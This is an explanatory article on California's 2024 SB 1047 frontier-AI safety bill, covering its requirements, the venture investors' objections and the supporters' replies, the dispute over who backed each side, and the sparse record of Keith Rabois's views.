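# Keith Rabois and the 2024 investor opposition to California's SB 1047

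## What SB 1047 required and what Rabois is recorded as saying

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Its author was State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect. California lawmakers proposed dozens of AI bills that year, and according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), none drew more disdain from large technology companies, startup founders and investors. Keith Rabois is a venture capitalist at Khosla Ventures, but his own view of the bill is hard to establish.

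### The models it covered

The bill's duties fell on developers of "covered models". The final text appears in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It covered a model if its training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described models trained with that much computation as substantially more powerful than any that existed when he introduced the bill.

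A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the full set of duties. Below that level the original developer stayed responsible, because its duties extended to "covered model derivatives". These also included unmodified copies, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software.

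The drafters worded the clause on light fine-tuning clumsily. It describes a copy of a model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that hobbyists and small startups do. But in the comments under the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*, both Aaronson and the clause's critics assumed that a developer would also be responsible for cheap fine-tunes of its model.

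From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset the compute figures every year, while the dollar amounts could change only with inflation. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed that only new legislation could alter the $100 million figure, and called the bill's requirements "not onerous". Zvi Mowshowitz's rule of thumb in *Guide to SB 1047* was that the bill applied only to those who spent $100 million training a model, spent $10 million fine-tuning such a model, or rented out a very large computing cluster.

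### What developers had to do

The duties all referred to "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The model had to have caused the harm or materially enabled it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a public textbook, did not count.

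Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. Most of the scheme rested on this document. In it the developer had to set out:

- how it would test the model for the risk of critical harm, and how the tests allowed for later modification of the model;
- which safeguards it would use;
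- the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown;
- how it could change the protocol itself.

The safety protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Senior staff had to oversee compliance, and the company had to review the protocol every year. The company also had to publish it, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The attorney general could demand the unredacted version.

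The shutdown duty, which critics called a "kill switch", was narrower than that name might suggest. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy or derivative under the developer's control. The definition excluded copies on other people's machines, including those of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill did not define unreasonable risk or list tests that a model had to pass. Developers owed "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. A court was to weigh the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company had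 followed it, how it compared with those of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. Much would therefore have depended on what the leading laboratories were already doing.

The bill also required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The bill gave developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model acting without a user's request, that raised the risk of critical harm.

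The whistleblower rules applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The protection applied even if the company had broken no law or the dangerous model was too small to be a "covered model". "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess critical harm. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send each complainant a monthly update.

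One set of duties applied to operators of large computing clusters, whether or not they built AI models themselves. If a customer wanted enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train such a model, and had to be able to cut off its access. A cluster had to have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second to meet the bill's definition. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

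### Penalties, the oversight board and CalCompute

The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages, an injunction and civil penalties. A developer that broke its safety duties faced civil penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. Cluster operators and auditors faced much smaller fines, starting at $50,000.

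The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry, academics and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated. The Government Operations Agency would have written the rules on thresholds and audits, subject to the board's approval.

CalCompute, the public computing cluster, was the part of the bill that Wiener's office presented as a benefit to startups and researchers. SB 1047 provided only for planning the cluster, through a consortium of 14 people from universities, labor organizations, public-interest groups and state agencies. The consortium was to report on the cluster's cost, funding and management by 1 January 2026, and to try to place it within the University of California. Even the planning depended on the legislature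 funding it in a later budget.

### From introduction to the final votes

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. Wiener's office promised at the time that the bill would create "no new obligations for startups or business customers of AI products". The February version required cloud companies and developers of frontier models to offer transparent prices without discrimination, a requirement absent from the final text.

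The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, according to Anjney Midha's (2024) *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Aaronson reported the vote as 32 to 1. That draft was harsher than the one that reached the governor. Midha described a requirement that developers certify, before training their models, what the models would not enable. Developers would have to send these certifications to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, so a false one could be a crime.

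Both features were still in the bill in mid-August, when opposition was growing fast. Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024), from 13 August, described the bill as setting up a new government agency for AI and listed criminal penalties among critics' objections. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists two further rounds of amendment, on 19 and 22 August. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division. Developers would still have signed statements of compliance, but sent them to the attorney general, and the Government Operations Agency would have taken over the rule-making. The amendments also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care.

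How much this softened the bill depends on the objection. Even *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, acknowledged that the text had improved on criminal liability, but complained that the remaining fines could still bankrupt an individual or a small company. That complaint is weak for the $100 million training threshold, since few individuals or small companies spend that much on a training run. It is stronger for the $10 million fine-tuning threshold, which a well-funded startup could conceivably reach.

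The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September. *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024), by the law firm Covington, predicted that if Newsom signed, SB 1047 would join a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination as a de facto American standard, because Congress had passed nothing of its own.

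### Keith Rabois

Rabois was an executive at PayPal and later at the payments company Square, and has been a managing director at Khosla Ventures since 2024. He has long criticized San Francisco as a place to start companies, but those complaints are about the city and began well before SB 1047, so they are poor evidence of what he thought about a state bill on AI safety.

A limited search of X found no dated posts by Rabois about SB 1047, Scott Wiener or effective altruism, the charitable movement whose donors fund some work on catastrophic AI risk. He may have written posts that the search missed or that he later deleted. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Rabois's firm, spoke publicly about Wiener, but Khosla's remarks are not evidence of Rabois's opinion.

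Rabois's comments on AI mostly concern investment. In April 2023, he warned American investors against helping China build its own version of OpenAI, Mollman reported in Fortune (*American investors shouldn't be 'arming the enemy'*, 2023). He evidently saw advanced AI as a national rivalry ten months before Wiener introduced the bill. But his warning was about where Americans should invest and has no bearing on which precautions an American developer should take.

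His personal stake in the field seems to have grown mainly after the veto. TBPN Digest's *Keith Rabois on founder mode, Airbnb's pivot, AI consolidation* (2025), a summary of a May 2025 interview, reports that six of his last 11 investments were in AI companies, compared with none a year earlier, about when the California Senate voted on SB 1047. In a second interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Keith Rabois* (2025), he demanded that companies selling AI applications have a positive gross margin from the start. He also thought OpenAI could be worth $4 trillion if it stayed focused, but that working on artificial general intelligence, hardware and science at the same time might distract it.

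Rabois's one dated remark on AI safety comes from October 2025, more than a year after the veto. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had accused the AI company Anthropic of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" with its talk of danger. Rabois, whose husband serves in the Trump administration, joined the criticism on X, writing that if Anthropic believed its own rhetoric about safety, "they can always shut down the company" and lobby afterwards. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI aligns with Trump while Anthropic fights regulation* reproduces the post. Rabois was accusing Anthropic of insincerity, not making a claim about whether AI is dangerous or what a law should require, and a firm could be sincere and still think it safer to stay in the industry than to leave it to others. He did not mention SB 1047, although Anthropic had said in 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its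 costs.

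## The investors' arguments against the bill and the supporters' replies

Rabois is not known to have written out a case against SB 1047, but other investors argued theirs at length in the summer of 2024. The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter to the Assembly from about 140 AI startups. Gardiner and Korte (2024) reported the letter in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* on 21 June, two days after Andreessen Horowitz published an interview with its general partner Midha. Senator Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

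Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a 14-page letter from the firm's chief legal officer, followed on 2 August. Four days later, the National Venture Capital Association made much the same case more briefly in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee (NVCA 2024). Both letters came before the August amendments.

### Liability for other people's misuse

Y Combinator and the founders argued that people who misuse a model are to blame for the misuse, since its developer cannot foresee every application. Their most quoted claim, about the perjury penalty for false certifications, was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, 2024). Midha compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for every accident in a car that the driver had modified.

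Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false". Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest but mistaken prediction about a model is not perjury. Andreessen Horowitz replied that California's actual test is willfulness, but by the firm's own account willfulness includes knowing the facts, and an executive who fails to foresee a misuse does not know them. The founders had misdescribed the bill, and the journalist Garrison Lovely fairly called their claim "flatly untrue" in *Lies and deception*.

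Chris Lengerich, who founded the startup Context Fund, made a better version of the objection. He told Bloomberg Law (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, 2024) that perjury suits statements about the past, but nobody can know how a jury ten years later will judge a forecast about a general-purpose technology. Andreessen Horowitz plausibly predicted that lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certifications less informative. The argument about jail no longer applied after the perjury penalty was removed in August. But the annual statement still had to assess the same possible harms, so some of the incentive to pad it would have remained.

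Opponents also objected that developers would have to prove a negative. Early drafts exempted developers from most duties if they determined, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* interpreted this "limited duty exemption" as requiring developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model before testing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) also found the timing confusing, and the committee removed the exemption in June. In August, NVCA still objected to a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities, but that phrase came from the April draft, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024),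 and had been removed by early June.

Both sides overstated their case on civil liability. Wiener argued that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under tort law, whereas SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue, and only after a catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between software companies and their customers usually block negligence claims for purely economic losses. That argument hardly applies to the harms the bill addressed, because people injured in an attack on a power grid have no contract with the developer and their losses are not purely economic.

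But Wiener was wrong that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. By the committee's account, the June version already let the attorney general act on an imminent threat. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), went further and allowed a suit for an injunction over any violation. It also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto its customers. The bill therefore created new liability, but much less than Midha suggested. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken its duty of care just because someone misused its model.

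Y Combinator also complained that the bill was vague. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the founders feared that its terms would be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like". They thought the bill might even cover Google's search algorithm. Wiener replied that the definition of AI was broad because the training thresholds narrowed the bill's scope. Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger objection to the term "reasonable assurance", which the bill explained only by noting that it did not mean certainty. The August change to "reasonable care" largely answered that objection, although no court had yet applied the new standard to a frontier model.

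### Startups and the price of computing

Y Combinator's head of public policy, Luther Lowe, presented the June letter as the voice of "Little Tech", the firm's name for startups as a political interest. Wiener replied that the bill did not apply to startups.

Midha argued that the threshold would soon cover many more developers, because better algorithms would let them match the abilities of a 10^26-operation model with far less computation. That does not follow, because a model that needs less computation is more likely to fall below the threshold. Cheaper hardware could also take models out of the bill. A model had to meet both the computation and cost thresholds, so if the price of 10^26 operations fell from $110 million to $55 million, a training run of that size would no longer be covered. Midha and his interviewer compared the threshold to old limits on supercomputers that a modern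 phone would exceed, but the comparison works only for a limit on computing power with no cost threshold.

He also asked whether salaries and data counted towards the $100 million. The June draft already counted only computing costs, but it was less clear about whether failed or preliminary runs were included.

Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. This shows that some startups could afford to train a model covered by the bill, and Wiener should not have implied that none ever would. But the bill's threshold was based on the computing cost of a single model, not on how much money a company had raised.

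The firm also claimed that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and that the number would at least triple within a year. The firm misread the threshold, which counted only computation that someone added to a model the bill already covered. The three models had used that much computation in their entire training. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations, so there was no covered model to fine-tune. The firm also wrongly claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way." The duties fell on developers, and making small changes to a model did not make someone a developer.

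The firm had, however, found a real gap in the early August text. The fine-tuning threshold had no dollar figure, and a state agency could later have changed the number of operations. Wiener had written that the bill covered "only models that cost over $100 million to train", though he acknowledged elsewhere in the same letter that heavy fine-tuning also counted. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

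Midha called the bill regulatory capture, meaning rules that established firms shape to hold back competitors, because large companies have "armies of lawyers" and small ones do not. Compliance costs do weigh more on a company with one large model than on Google. But Google and Meta both opposed the bill, which would be odd if they stood to gain from it. The Markup quoted Google's warning that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

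### A $5 million startup and a $120 million developer

Suppose a developer spends $120 million on computing to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes its parameters. A startup downloads the model and spends $5 million on fine-tuning. At the same price per operation, that buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the fine-tuning threshold. Under the enrolled text, the two companies would have had the following duties.

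| | Developer | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Developer of a covered model | Not a developer under the bill |
| Before training | Security measures, a shutdown capability, a published safety protocol | Nothing |
| Before release | A risk assessment, test records, reasonable safeguards; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Nothing |
| After release | A compliance statement within 30 days and then every year, annual audits from 2026, incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing |
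| Largest civil penalty | $12 million for a first violation, $36 million for a later one | None |

The whistleblower rules would have applied to the startup only if it worked as a contractor for a developer. Both companies could still have faced ordinary lawsuits. If the startup had built on any open-weight model available in mid-2024, neither it nor the original developer would have had any duties under the bill, because none of those models was large enough to be covered.

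At this price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. If the price had later fallen to a sixth of this level, the startup's $5 million would have bought that many operations, and the July text would have made it a developer with the full set of duties. Cheaper computing therefore did threaten startups, but through fine-tuning rather than the training threshold that Midha attacked. The August amendments removed this threat with the $10 million minimum.

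### Open-weight models

Another question was who would be responsible for a model after a startup modified it. Y Combinator's founders feared that the original developer would have to be able to shut down the modified copy, a requirement they called a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Many startups build on models they could not afford to train. In June, opponents told Bloomberg Law that a company like Meta might stop publishing its models to limit its liability, which would leave those startups without models to build on.

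Wiener replied that a developer needed to shut down only what it controlled, and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear". The amendments were not quite that clear, because, as Andreessen Horowitz noticed, the definition applied the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. This was probably harmless, since the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, but the August amendments added the missing words anyway. Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch inside a model, but the bill did not require that design. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could build the shutdown into the hardware that ran the model.

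Responsibility for modified copies was a much harder problem. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in *Blenders versus bombs* that nobody knows how to stop people from fine-tuning away the safety training of an open model. The committee, which supported the bill, also had doubts. Based on a leak it did not fully trust, it put the training data of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, roughly one 65-millionth of that amount, was enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Yet under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible until someone had added nearly a third of the computation used in the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. Its remedy was the state's power to adjust the threshold.

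The August amendments reduced this problem but did not remove it. They required reasonable care, a standard that was easier to meet for copies that strangers had modified, and made a developer responsible only for harm its model had "materially" enabled. The developer still could not release a model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. That would have been manageable for a model with no dangerous abilities to unlock. But if fine-tuning could unlock such abilities and no safeguard could survive fine-tuning, the developer could hardly have published the parameters lawfully.

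Supporters could defend that outcome as the purpose of the bill, but it does not fit Wiener's statement that SB 1047 "does nothing to stifle" open-source development. Nobody in 2024 had good evidence for predicting how many models would ever be in that position. Wiener also pointed to an advisory council for open-source AI and a reserved seat on the oversight board, but only the board seat remained in the enrolled text.

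### Leaving California

The National Venture Capital Association counted more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020. It warned that even a slight exodus would hurt the state budget, which relies heavily on capital gains taxes. Y Combinator's founders thought the bill would cause such an exodus, because companies elsewhere "will be free from this burden as written".

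Wiener replied that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" and that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, as the state's privacy law does. He said few AI companies would stop doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy.

Neither side described the bill's text accurately, since it neither exempted companies outside California nor limited its coverage to developers doing business there. Andreessen Horowitz noticed this and argued that a developer could escape the bill by leaving, because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. The firm also thought the bill violated the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine against state laws that burden interstate trade out of proportion to their local benefits. It relied on a 2023 Supreme Court case, but in that case the Court let California keep its rules on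 pork sold in the state, even though farmers in other states raise most of the pigs. A Texas developer that sold Californians access to its model would probably have had trouble escaping the release rules. It is less certain that California could have regulated how that developer trained the model in Texas. The August amendments didn't settle how the bill applied to developers outside the state, and after the veto no court had to decide.

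There was little evidence on either side about whether companies would have left California. Andreessen Horowitz noted that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023 and that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas, but neither had anything to do with AI safety rules. Representative Zoe Lofgren gave a more relevant example in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, writing that Meta had withheld an advanced model from Europe because of European regulation. However, withholding a model from a market is different from moving engineers out of it.

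In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), his answer to Lofgren, Wiener recalled that opponents had predicted the same exodus before the state's privacy law, and that it never came. NVCA's own figures support his point, since investors had put that $159 billion into a state already known for strict regulation. But these figures would not show whether a company had stayed in California and trained fewer models.

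### Rules for uses, and rules from Washington

Midha's basic objection was that the bill regulated models at all. "There should be zero liability at the model layer," he argued, because a model is a neutral tool, like a database, and the law should pursue the people who misuse it. Ng similarly compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or many other machines. He argued that an inspector can judge whether a blender is safe, but not by examining its motor. Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

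This was a disagreement of principle that no amendment could have resolved. The investors' view works well for AI in hiring or medicine, where a company stands between the model and the person it might harm, and a regulator can inspect that company's product. It works less well when someone asks a model directly for help with a pathogen, because there is no such product to inspect and criminal law may be enforced only after the attack. Wiener cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Midha dismissed such concerns as largely "science fiction". Much of the argument over where to place the rules depended on that difference in forecasts. Wiener also complained that neither firm had suggested another way to reduce the risk, although Midha had proposed spending more on defensive AI and enforcement,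 without giving details of either.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) wanted national rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing guidelines. The association argued that a separate California scheme would add confusion and cost with little gain in safety.

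Wiener replied that Congress was not going to act. He wrote to Lofgren that, apart from the law against TikTok, it had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". California had stepped in before, on privacy and net neutrality. In a California State Senate press release, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called the state "a natural place for that to start". The leading laboratories had already promised the White House to test their models, and Wiener wanted to make the promise binding before competition or a change of management weakened it. The executive order had a similar weakness, since any later president could revoke it.

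The drafters tried to limit conflict with federal policy. The enrolled bill did not apply where federal law pre-empted it, and it required California's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with NIST's. Developers had to consider NIST's guidance but did not have to follow it. Supporters made this point in *Setting the Record Straight*, replying to House Democrats who had claimed otherwise. These provisions could not stop other states from writing different rules, and only Congress could have resolved that part of NVCA's objection.

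## The dispute over who stood behind each side

While investors and Wiener argued over the text of SB 1047, a second dispute developed over who wanted the bill and why. Some opponents traced it to effective altruists who feared human extinction. Others thought large AI companies wanted it as a barrier against competitors. Supporters replied that the opponents had money at stake and did not always mention it. Rabois is not known to have taken part in this dispute in 2024.

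### Effective altruists and "doomers"

Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, said "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of EA-affiliated groups that supported the bill, as Goldman reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). Some of these groups had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Brian Chau went further in his newsletter, From the New World, calling the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) an "extremist organization" and "SBF-funded", a reference to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Chau argued that people who expect AI research to cause human extinction would design a bill to damage the research itself, and that this explained why SB 1047 did not focus on malicious use.

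The policy writer Dean Ball gave the most detailed version in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article for Pirate Wires. Ball wrote that politicians felt they had to regulate AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that effective altruists led and funded almost all the groups with plans to offer. In Washington, more than 150 people from companies, universities, unions and civil rights groups then took part in Senate forums, and the senators came away wary of heavy rules. Ball thought Sacramento had no such debate. Wiener turned to CAIS and its leader, Dan Hendrycks, who co-sponsored the bill while "drafting it in all but name".

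Ball was largely right about the center's role. The center's lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors, and in California a bill's sponsors commonly help write it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that it owed "much of its specifics" to the three groups.

CAIS had also received a great deal of EA money. Bankman-Fried gave it $6.5 million in 2022, according to Nover's *Hard Numbers*. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, made four grants. The first appears in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* and the last in *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

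| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried | $6,500,000 | Not stated | Nover |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes | Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 | General support | Good Ventures |
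| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,866,559 | Exit grant, about a year of running costs | Good Ventures |

Open Philanthropy's four grants total about $12.5 million, more than the "nearly $10m" that Ball reported. Chau's description "SBF-funded" was true of 2022 but misleading about the bill, because FTX collapsed more than a year before Wiener introduced it. By October 2023, the exchange's new managers were demanding information about the payments, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The exit grant is more relevant because, although Open Philanthropy was ending its support, a year's running costs from October 2023 would have lasted for most of the bill's time in the legislature. The grants went to the center, not its lobbying arm, but this distinction matters little because the center had set up the lobbying arm.

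The EA account fits the other two sponsors less well. A group of teenagers founded Encode Justice to give young people a say on AI. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the public to share in the benefits of AI, came up with the idea for CalCompute. Alexander, who sympathized with the EA side, joked that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy" and that someone had merged its wish list with the safety advocates'. When the Senate passed the bill, Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed a future in which technology would serve more than "a few powerful tech companies".

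The sponsors also did not present the bill as protection against extinction. Lovely reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) that Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security California and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice all said they were far more concerned with lesser catastrophes. The bill's definition of critical harm, with its $500 million threshold, is consistent with that concern.

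Ball claimed that almost everyone relevant outside the EA community opposed the bill, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" in support.

Ball's argument about Wiener's past is weaker still. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball took this as a sign of long-standing EA influence over the senator. But Wiener represents a city with a severe housing shortage and had his own reasons to want more building, and grants for housing advocacy don't show that the donor influenced his position on AI.

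### The large AI companies

The second account may have originated in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI. Goldman noted that many people suspected Altman's motives. Chau predicted that SB 1047 would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups", and after the veto the conservative media-watch site NewsBusters ran the headline "California's Gavin Newsom Makes SHOCK Decision on Google-Favoring AI Bill".

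OpenAI joined Google and Meta in opposing the bill and argued in an August letter that Congress should make the rules, according to Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024). A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but preferred a national law. TechNet and the AI Alliance also lobbied against the bill. TechNet was a trade association whose members included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance. Wiener told a town hall that the big companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

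Anthropic came closest to shaping the text. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered this kind of regulation premature. The company then sent Wiener a "support if amended" letter. It mainly wanted the bill to drop enforcement before any harm had occurred and instead hold developers liable if a poor safety plan led to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted part of this, and Anthropic later said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, a weaker endorsement than the "support" Alexander attributes to it. A large company did influence the bill, but the change it wanted most would have loosened the rules for every covered developer, including any startup that grew large enough to be covered. A company seeking a barrier against competitors would have asked for stricter rules.

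Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures offered a subtler version in a Government Technology op-ed, *Calif. AI Bill Misunderstands Path of Progress*, blaming "commercial interests who are behind in the race" for encouraging the bill. His claim is consistent with the leaders' opposition, since companies that were behind might welcome a law that slowed everyone down.

Khosla did not name a company. The best candidate is xAI, which Elon Musk had founded the year before. Musk posted on 26 August that California "should probably pass" the bill, calling it "a tough call", as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (2024). Musk is an unlikely instigator because he posted this two days before the Assembly vote and more than six months after Wiener introduced the bill. Hendrycks advised xAI on safety, and Alexander guessed that he had helped to persuade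 Musk, which would mean that the sponsor influenced the company rather than the reverse.

The companies' opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against the claim that they were behind it, but it doesn't prove that the bill would have left competition unharmed. A law can favor large firms that never asked for it, so the claim about SB 1047's effects has to be judged on the text of the bill.

### The supporters' coalition

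Alexander's history of the campaign, published after the veto, is partisan because it relies mostly on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill. He is also frank about how mixed the coalition was. Wiener got the idea partly from "AI salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology. Alexander valued Musk's support above all because nobody could dismiss Musk as a Democrat who wanted to crush progress.

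Support from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the bill scientific credibility. Lovely pointed out that they and Yann LeCun are often called the three godfathers of modern AI. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, firmly opposed the bill, as did Andrew Ng and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. With eminent researchers on both sides, reputation could not settle the dispute. But Hinton and Bengio's support makes it hard to describe concern about AI catastrophes as confined to one charitable movement.

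Alexander conceded that the letter to Newsom from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was mainly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. A later open letter from people in show business focused more on the largest risks. Ball complained that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred union members who knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some of them dismissed it. He may have been right, but the complaint is hard to reconcile with his earlier article, because a union that cared mostly about jobs was hardly a front for effective altruism.

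Supporters also said the public backed the bill. Alexander wrote that opponents had released a poll with loaded wording, so people from both sides wrote a fairer question together, and Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25. Few respondents are likely to have known what a derivative model was, so the result is better evidence of a general wish for AI regulation than of support for this particular bill.

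### The opponents' investments

Li wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, and prominent opponents in Congress cited the article. Lovely replied in The Nation that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's AI startup and that the Fortune article did not mention this. In Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), Lovely extended the complaint to the letter from members of Congress and a statement by Nancy Pelosi, both of which relied on Li's standing as a scientist.

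Andreessen Horowitz did invest in Li's company, World Labs, co-leading a $230 million round with two other firms, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. The investment was no secret, since Lovely reported it in mid-August, but the op-ed should have mentioned it. Fortune (2024) did name the startup alongside Li's opposition when it reported the veto. Lovely's article in The Nation includes no reply from Li or Andreessen Horowitz.

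Andreessen Horowitz also held stakes in OpenAI and Facebook, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. Lovely thought this discredited the firm's claim to speak for "Little Tech", but that goes too far, because the firm had also invested in many small companies. Still, the firm partly owned some of the large companies that it warned the law would help.

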